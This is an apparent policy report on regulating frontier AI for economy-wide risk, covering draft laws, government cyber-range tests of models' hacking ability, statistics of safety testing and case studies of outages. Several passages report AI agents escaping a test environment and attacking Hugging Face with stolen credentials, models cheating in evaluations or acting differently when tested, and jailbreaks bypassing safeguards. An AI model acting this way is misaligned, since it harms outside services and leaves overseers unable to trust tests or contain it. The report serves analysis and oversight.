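The EU's count of 10,000 business users is the closest to a measure of dependence, but it treats all users alike. Ten thousand hairdressers using a model to write advertisements would trigger the presumption, but the 100 largest banks using it would not. Many banks also buy models through cloud companies, so they may not be among the developer's registered users. A better measure would give more weight to important customers and critical uses, as the EU test for banks' suppliers does.

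AI laws can use different thresholds for different risks, just as the Seveso rules set a separate limit for each dangerous substance. Lawmakers could use computing power to decide which models to test for misuse, and the level of dependence on a developer to decide whether that developer must keep spare capacity. The dependence threshold would apply to far fewer companies than a general AI law, and a developer could cross it years after releasing a model.

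### The FRONTIER Act since July

The bill grew out of a 269-page draft from June that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. House Democrats' own AI commission opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The shorter July version went to two committees. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter, called for a September committee vote and, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but it has not passed either chamber.

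Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like that it leaves technical standards out of the statute. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensed inspectors can change their methods as models and good practice change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the act offers whistleblowers no way to report violations and would displace state safeguards. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision.

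A more practical criticism comes from *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill makes a new under secretary of commerce responsible for writing rules, reading incident reports and licensing inspectors, but it creates the position in a definition and authorises no budget for it. The bill's only fees would fund a register of developers. An office without expert staff would struggle to judge whether inspectors' methods worked, and the system depends on that judgement.

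On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws, but she has not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte has not agreed to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The current bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

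### Aims and results

The texts are good evidence of which dangers lawmakers had in mind. American definitions repeatedly mention weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, but never economic dependence. This omission does not prove that lawmakers consider dependence harmless, since they may expect financial regulators to deal with it, and the EU already has a separate law for banks' suppliers. Legislators also copied much of the wording from one another, which makes the repetition weaker evidence. Three texts that use $1 billion, for example, do not amount to three separate judgements that the figure is right.

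Lawmakers also had aims unrelated to the size of the danger. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists protection from catastrophic risk alongside clear rules for developers, American leadership in AI and a single national standard. A company might support the bill only because it wants a single national standard.

It is too early to know whether these laws make anyone safer. California's has been in force for less than a year, the Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, and New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect. The size of the penalties is a poor guide to their effect, because a company may care more about bad publicity than about fines. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Incident counts will not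 settle the question soon, because developers had no general duty to report incidents before these laws, so there is no earlier record to compare them with. Europe had the same problem with chemical accidents before Seveso.

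## Tests of what frontier models can do

If lawmakers wrote a capability threshold into law, officials would need tests to show which models exceeded it. The most developed tests relevant to the economy measure how well a model can break into computer networks. They help answer two questions raised by the economic criteria, namely whether a model could cause harm that spreads to outsiders and exceeds what its developer could pay, and whether the state can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

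### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and counts how often a model can take one over without human help. Taking over The Last Ones, the network it used in April 2026, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

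| Month in 2026 | Network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
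| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and incurred no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The new network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed.

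With so few attempts, chance could explain some of the differences. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so Mythos Preview's improvement between April and May may be partly luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true rate of at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The conditions in December still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automatic protection software but no security team, had one standard Windows protection switched off, and lacked the latest security patches. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. However, AISI thinks that a larger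 computing budget, better tools or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In July, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had published estimates for older models in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). They assumed that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. They put the cost at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

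The BIS figures are costs per attempt. If GPT-5.5 costs $1,000 to $2,000 per attempt and succeeds three times in ten, each success costs about $3,300 to $6,700. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 is 20 to 40 times less, even though it took over a better protected network. This comparison is rough, because the BIS economists estimated the cost of a typical attack and AISI reported actual runs. The cheapest models may be poor value for criminals. If a $50 attempt works once in a thousand tries, each success costs $50,000.

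Tests on real products show slower progress. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones. These rates are two to five times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges.

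### From one network to the whole economy

To damage the wider economy and not just one company, an attacker would also have to do several things that AISI's tests do not measure:

- get round the developer's safeguards and its monitoring of customers
- gain access to a real organisation from outside
- avoid, or act faster than, a security team that is watching
- disrupt many firms at once, or a supplier that they all share
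- keep services down for longer than backups and manual procedures can cope

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI says safeguards, access and detection remain important barriers.

Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting round the safeguards, a 20 per cent chance of then gaining access, a 90 per cent chance of taking over the network and a 20 per cent chance of avoiding the defenders, and that the damage then has a 5 per cent chance of spreading through the economy. Multiplying these gives about one chance in 1,850 of economy-wide damage. AISI's tests provide evidence only about the chance of taking over the network, and raising that to 100 per cent would change the result only to one in 1,667. The other four probabilities now matter far more, and nobody has measured them well.

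A low chance of disaster per attempt is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 in computing, and if they were independent, there would be a 42 per cent chance of at least one economic disaster. They would not be independent, however, because a safeguard that stops one attempt may stop them all.

Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have described greater risks than the tests have shown. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given how poorly many organisations protect themselves. In November the agency told Britain to expect an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two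 years*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI had made it possible to exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, rather than creating new ways to attack.

Some sceptics think the danger is exaggerated. They point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, as the research group Epoch AI notes. This is reasonable evidence against predictions of a disaster within weeks, but weaker evidence about attacks that take months to prepare. The public version of GPT-5.5 also had safeguards that AISI's tests do not include.

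### The same abilities in defence

A model that can find software flaws for criminals can also find them for the companies that need to repair them. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security repairs to the Firefox web browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The number of critical software flaws published worldwide also rose, from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day in spring 2026. This count alone does not show whether defenders are clearing a backlog or attackers have more flaws to choose from.

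DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) observes that tests in artificial settings give only a limited understanding of the real world. Partly for this reason, the British government has begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence. Trials like these could show whether models help a security team enough to offset the help they give attackers.

Defence may depend mainly on spending. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discusses Drew Breunig's argument that a defender must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs may favour attackers, who need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every system all the time. Defenders also have trouble sharing the cost. If a $1 million search of widely used software would prevent $5 million of expected losses, spread equally over 1,000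 banks, each bank would gain only $5,000, so none would pay for the search on its own.

A licensing authority cannot tell from a high hacking score alone whether a model is dangerous. The same model might do great harm if anyone could use it without safeguards, but prevent harm if only banks and software companies could use it. Refusing it a licence would keep it from everyone, including those companies.

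### How many trials would show that a model is safe

Suppose a regulator will license a model only if the chance of a serious failure is below one in 10,000 each time somebody uses it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one that solves

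(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, p is very close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the regulator can be confident only that the rate is below 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

A large developer could afford to run 30,000 trials, which would cost about $5 million at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and take under three weeks with 1,000 copies of the model working in parallel. But a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still allow up to 100,000 serious failures a year in a model used a billion times a year. Testing to the aircraft standard of one in a billion would take 3 billion trials and cost about $500 billion.

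The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5.5's record. Seven months without an economy-wide cyber disaster are consistent with a risk of up to 35 per cent a month. Few people think the risk is anywhere near that high, but they need other evidence to show that it is lower.

### Why real use differs from the trials

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might reach 30,000 trials by running 100 different scenarios 300 times each. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, this amounts to only 100 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Writing 30,000 scenarios that differ in the ways that matter would be much harder than paying to run them.

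The trials must also resemble the model's real use, which is impossible to guarantee because criminals look for requests that work and try again when one fails. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, requests designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and found that it refused 91.5 per cent of those seeking help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, a person who made 20 would have an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also watches for high-risk users and applies stricter limits to them, so a persistent attacker might lose access before getting through.

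According to its safety overview, OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and uses automated attackers to look for more. Neither method can cover every jailbreak that people will invent after release. Once one person finds a jailbreak that works, thousands of others can copy it, and for them the safeguards may fail close to 100 per cent of the time, whatever the average failure rate was in testing. Metal aircraft parts also crack in unexpected ways, but people don't search for ways to make them crack and publish instructions.

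Honest users can also change what a model can do after it has been tested. A company may connect it to a payment system months later, or give it tools that the testers never considered. Developers also update their models. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May succeeded against a network that the April version had failed to beat. Even an unchanged model can do more if users pay for more computing. AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

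Some scores are also hard to interpret. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success may not show the skill the testers meant to measure. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use.

Testing a single model, however many times, cannot measure the danger of many firms relying on it. A model could pass a million trials before release and become dangerous two years later because 40 banks had adopted it.

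### Tests that wear out

In April AISI warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy a test to distinguish between the best models. Eight months later, two models had beaten its hardened network every time. A test that every new model passes shows only that they all have at least a certain ability, so a regulator could not use it to decide which needs tighter restrictions.

AISI has had the same trouble with its shorter hacking tasks. It uses these to estimate the length of the longest task a model can usually complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly twice as fast as it had estimated in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can still produce an estimate only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth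 of the budget for its simulated networks, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate one.

A model can also score too highly on an old test because it has seen the answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the Italian technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which is based on known software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but a regulator who saw only the first score could not tell how much of it came from memory.

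METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, has found this problem well beyond hacking. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The best public models now complete half of METR's tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, testers will need tasks of about 270 hours in a year. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person, and the models would keep improving in the meantime.

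Most of METR's long tasks have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on some tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, so METR cannot yet rely on models to replace outdated tests.

Critics such as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that checkable tasks make models look better than they are, because real work is messier. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks than the charts predict. In hacking, each step gives immediate feedback on whether it worked, as Aldasoro and colleagues explain. The objection is therefore weaker for hacking than for claims that a model could plan and carry out an attack on a whole economy.

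Inspectors could instead look inside the company, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could insist on seeing everything, though it might have to keep the same evidence from the public. It would also have to interpret that evidence, and METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible explanations.

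For these reasons Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, conclude that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They propose that a new US standards body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of approving a single model at a single point in time. The body would also state that its early findings are provisional. Aviation regulators already take a similar approach to software. This approach works only if good procedures produce safe models, and nobody has enough experience with frontier AI to know how often they do.

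### Acting without proof of safety

No current test can show that a frontier model is safe, as opponents of licensing point out. But a regulator can justify a delay without such proof, because showing that a model can do something dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it cannot. If twelve out of twelve attacks succeed, that is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. If none succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

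Suppose delaying a model's release by two months would cost its users $2 billion in benefits. Releasing it now carries a 5 per cent chance that attackers will use it to do $100 billion of damage, and two months of repairs would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The delay prevents $4 billion of expected damage, more than the $2 billion it costs, so it is worthwhile even though the model will still not be safe when it is released. The regulator has to estimate how much the repairs would reduce the risk, which a hacking test cannot measure.

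Restricting access to a model can sacrifice less than delaying its release, since some of the benefits start at once. In April Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The head start is short. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by this summer. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models during 2027. If one developer held back a model for a year, defenders would probably have much less than a year to prepare.

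In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for governments under which developers would have to test their most capable models and hire independent evaluators. An agency could seek to block or restrict a model if the tests were missing or inadequate, or if they found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk. Unlike a medicine, which needs a licence before it can be sold, the model would go on sale unless somebody found evidence against it.

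Such a rule depends on evaluators testing for the right risks. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and AI research that could make any of these worse. It would not require anyone to test what happens when a model that many banks use for payments stops working.

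## Incidents and outages that spread across many firms

Hacking tests end when a model takes over one network, so they don't measure how far the damage would spread to other firms. Only real failures provide that evidence, and the best-measured one did not involve AI.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the operating system. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but 8.5 million machines already had it. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, put this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. Many machines needed somebody to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take one person more than 1,000 years of full-time work. Nearly all the machines were running again after ten days.

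CrowdStrike had about 15 per cent of the market for security software, but its customers included many large companies in the same few industries. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that its faulty update disrupted every airline in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and roughly three quarters of the leading banks and healthcare companies. Cyber Daily puts the figure for manufacturers at only 5 per cent. A regulator would not have known from CrowdStrike's market share alone that one mistake could disrupt all the big airlines on the same morning.

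Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) is the usual source for the cost of the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, estimated an average loss of $44 million per affected company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Dividing the $5.4 billion total by that average implies that about 120 companies lost money. The total excludes losses to Microsoft, smaller companies, other countries, stranded passengers and patients whose operations were postponed. But the US economy produces $5.4 billion in less than two hours, and even a worldwide loss ten times as large would be about 0.05 per cent of a year's global output.

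Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss, because large companies bear the first part of any loss and their policies have low limits. A company that lost $44 million, bore the first $10 million and had a limit of $6 million would collect $6 million, or 14 per cent of its loss. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. CIO Dive reports that this could be the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance.

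Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated that the outage cost it $500 million, while most of its rivals recovered within a day or two. This suggests that a company's preparations matter a great deal even when someone else is at fault. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's claims go ahead.

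### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026

The order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocked all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier, so few businesses can have built anything important on Fable 5, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. The Next Web reported that developers returned to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older Opus models, which were significantly worse for programming. Nobody has published a good measure of how quickly they switched or what it cost them. According to a press report, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the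 order, and then recovered.

Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic had given it to a small group of security partners, who used it to find and repair software flaws, so an order meant to prevent cyberattacks also took a tool away from defenders. These defenders were the first to get it back. Bove reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use it in the last week of June, before lifting the controls on both models.

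The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the commerce secretary lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

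A longer interruption might have left customers with fewer alternatives than they expected, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Outages at two developers are usually unrelated, but one government can restrict both in the same month. A bank in Frankfurt that uses one American model and keeps another as its backup has no protection against such restrictions.

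### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. On 8 July AI agents exploited a flaw in a software service and got out. OpenAI says the agents then found login details that users of other companies' services had left exposed online, and used some of these details to attack Hugging Face and one other service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, 11 days after the escape. By the next day it had contacted Hugging Face about replacing the stolen credentials.

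According to Willison's summary of METR's independent investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of those agents joined the attack. They reached only two outside services that OpenAI has acknowledged. There is no public estimate of the cost, but the attack led to California's lawsuit.

The agents' aims probably limited the damage more than OpenAI's monitoring did. The agents were trying to solve the tasks in their evaluation and had no reason to disable anything. Many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, so an attacker who wanted to do harm could have tried to plant malicious code in popular files. If that had worked, the code would have reached customers much as CrowdStrike's update did, but nobody would have announced the fault or explained how to fix it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now watches its agents' reasoning,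 tools and actions more closely.

### The PHP flaws, October 2026

Roughly 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In August, researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, used AI models to find flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The faulty code dated from 2012 or earlier. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* cites a finding that three independent teams discovered the flaws within about five weeks, so criminals with similar models could plausibly have found them too. People still contributed a good deal. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, a security consultant says a human decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004.

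PHP's developers planned a coordinated fix, but details leaked two days early and they rushed to release it on 21 October. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

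The danger is smaller than those numbers suggest. Webglobe, a hosting company with 1,200 servers, also received thousands of suspicious requests, but it told Lupa.cz that they were mostly automated scans for vulnerable servers. The first confirmed break-ins, on 24 October, were on decoy servers set up by researchers. Four days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, including one that led into a network linked to the US government. By mid-November, still only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. An attacker needs to know how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to find out remotely without crashing the program.

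Webglobe repaired the supported versions of PHP in about three hours but needed all of the next day to finish the oldest ones. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations across the web were too old to receive regular fixes, and that the foundation in charge of the language has one full-time employee. Ondřej Surý, a Czech engineer who does much of this work alongside another job, prepared repairs for many of the old versions.

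Most of the visible disruption came from precautions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider disconnecting any system they could not repair immediately. Services run by Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the foundation behind Wikipedia went offline, according to The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running*, and some Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services. Nobody has added up the cost. The attacks may also cause more damage, because thieves often use stolen passwords weeks or months later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*.

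### Six days of outages, November 2026

On Thursday 12 November a software bug disabled more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers for Microsoft 365, an email and office service. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) reports that email and meetings were disrupted for nearly 24 hours, with complaints from more than 90 countries. The next day a fault in air traffic systems stopped flights across the United States, and airlines cancelled about 12,500. The transportation secretary put the cost in the billions of dollars. By the following Tuesday JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had also suffered failures.

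Officials blamed the outages on old equipment, faulty updates and configuration mistakes. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found only one outage that anyone had publicly tied to AI. The director of national intelligence said the NSA's network failed while the agency was repairing a flaw that researchers had discovered with heavy use of AI. The NSA called the work scheduled routine maintenance. If the director's account is right, the failure is a small example of the danger of hurried repairs.

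Several experts doubted that so many failures could be a coincidence. The Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes one who called pure chance "statistically improbable" and pointed to some shared supplier, update or dependency. Whether this is right depends on how often such failures normally happen. If failures are independent and average one a week, six or more will fall in the same week about once in 1,700 weeks. If they average two a week, this will happen about once in 60 weeks. Journalists also report small failures more readily after a big one, which makes clusters look denser than they are.

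An official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, compared the number of outages with the previous 52 weeks and found it only "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). This is good evidence against a general breakdown. But a simple count gives an hour-long website failure the same weight as a nationwide halt to flights, so the number of outages could stay flat while the largest ones became more damaging.

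### How the cases compare

| Event | Outsiders affected | Speed | Recovery | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Passengers and patients | 78 minutes | Up to ten days | Few until staff repaired the machines |
| Anthropic's models | Few known | Immediate | 19 days for Fable 5 | Older Claude models and GPT-5.5 |
| Hugging Face | Two services | Five days from escape to the end of the break-in | Detection took 11 days | Other hosts, for some files |
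| PHP | Users of sites that closed | Hours | Hours to days for most sites, but stolen data stays stolen | None quickly; owners had to repair or disconnect |
| Microsoft 365 | Customers' clients and suppliers | Hours | Nearly 24 hours | Telephones and rival services |

None of these events came close to damaging the whole economy. The CrowdStrike outage and the halt to flights cost billions, but most of those affected could postpone what they were doing, such as taking a flight or sending emails. Payments are harder to postpone, but the JPMorgan failure slowed transactions at the largest US bank without stopping payments across the country.

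The three AI cases each tested a different weakness, but none tested what regulators fear most about dependence, which is the loss of a model that many banks have used for years. Anthropic's withdrawal came closest, but it was a very easy test because the order came soon after release. If it had come a year after release, companies would have had to rewrite instructions, repeat their checks and retrain staff before switching, and many would have been competing for the same spare computing capacity.

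### Near misses or proof of resilience

Aviation safety specialists would study all these cases closely. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and close calls from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the FAA usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that they report promptly. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they reveal weaknesses sooner, but this helps only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in a little over three years, a pattern the FAA had not noticed in the data it held.

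A less alarming reading of these incidents is that ordinary defences worked. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within hours, programmers repaired PHP over a few days, and Anthropic's customers went back to other models. Jonathan Hatzor, who runs Parametrix, said CrowdStrike's outage revealed the "boundaries" of a systemic cyber loss as well as its possible extent. Some security experts now consider the PHP alarm overblown. But successful and unnecessary precautions are hard to tell apart afterwards. The many old servers that stayed online offer a partial test. If many of them remained unrepaired and attackers still broke into very few, the difficulty of the attack protected the web more than the rush to disconnect did.

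A better way to choose between the readings is to ask what stopped each event and whether that would work again. Withdrawing a bad update, working by hand and keeping an older model available should all help next time. Other limits are less dependable. The PHP flaws were hard to exploit, but AI models are quickly getting better at exploiting such flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not trying to cause damage, and another attacker might be. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and told its customers how to fix it, which a saboteur would not do. The outages are therefore fairly good evidence of resilience to accidents, while the PHP and Hugging Face cases are closer to warnings.

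Nuclear regulators go further. When something goes wrong at a US reactor, NRC staff estimate how likely the event was to end in core damage, given what had already failed. If an event like the PHP flaws happens five times a year, and each has a one in 200 chance of causing economy-wide damage, such damage will occur once every 40 years on average. If the chance is one in 20,000, it will occur once every 4,000 years. Failure rates exist for a reactor's pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for banks' backup procedures or attackers' persistence.

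### Why a quiet record proves little

Frontier models became very good at hacking in April 2026, so the relevant record is about eight months long. A pessimist might expect them to cause an economy-wide disaster once every ten years on average, and an optimist once every 1,000 years. The pessimist would have put the chance of eight months without a disaster at 94 per cent, and the optimist at 99.9 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the pessimist's view a 48 per cent chance of being right. It would take about 30 years without a disaster to bring that down to 5 per cent, and the models would have changed greatly long before then.

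A handful of well-measured smaller outages also cannot show how often much larger ones will happen. Suppose a $5 billion outage happens every two years. If each tenfold increase in cost makes outages five times as rare, a $500 billion outage will happen every 50 years, at an average cost of $10 billion a year. If each tenfold increase makes them 20 times as rare, it will happen every 800 years, at an average cost of $625 million a year.

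Regulators could learn faster if companies had to report close calls as well as disasters. Anthropic's withdrawal was an unusual chance to find out how many businesses had no working backup, but no authority required businesses to report whether they had one.

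## Economic dependence on AI developers and estimates of loss

Regulators and investors have surveyed how many firms use AI, but hardly anyone has measured how quickly those firms could replace a model they lost.

### Who uses AI, and whose models they use

Banks have adopted AI faster than most businesses. About 90 per cent of the euro area's largest banks use it, according to European Central Bank figures from 2026 that Rodríguez Fernández cites. When British regulators surveyed 118 financial firms in 2024, 75 per cent said they used it. Three suppliers provided 44 per cent of the outside models, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

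These percentages probably overstate how much the firms relied on frontier developers at the time. The British survey included older kinds of machine learning, such as credit-scoring models, and large general-purpose models made up only 17 per cent of reported uses. In the 44 per cent figure, a chatbot that drafts emails also counts as much as a system that approves payments. But the survey is two years old, and firms have more reason to rely on today's much more capable models.

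*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. It finds only a small effect on productivity so far.

The damage from suddenly losing a technology such as AI can be much larger than the gain from adopting it. Suppose a bank replaces 200 payment checkers with an AI model and saves $20 million a year. If the model stops working, the bank cannot hire and train 200 people in a week, and the delayed payments may cost its customers far more than $20 million.

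Three developers supply most of the models that businesses use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) puts Anthropic's share of business use at 32 per cent, OpenAI's at 25 per cent and Google's at 20 per cent. The same figures appear in a July 2025 survey of about 150 technical managers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

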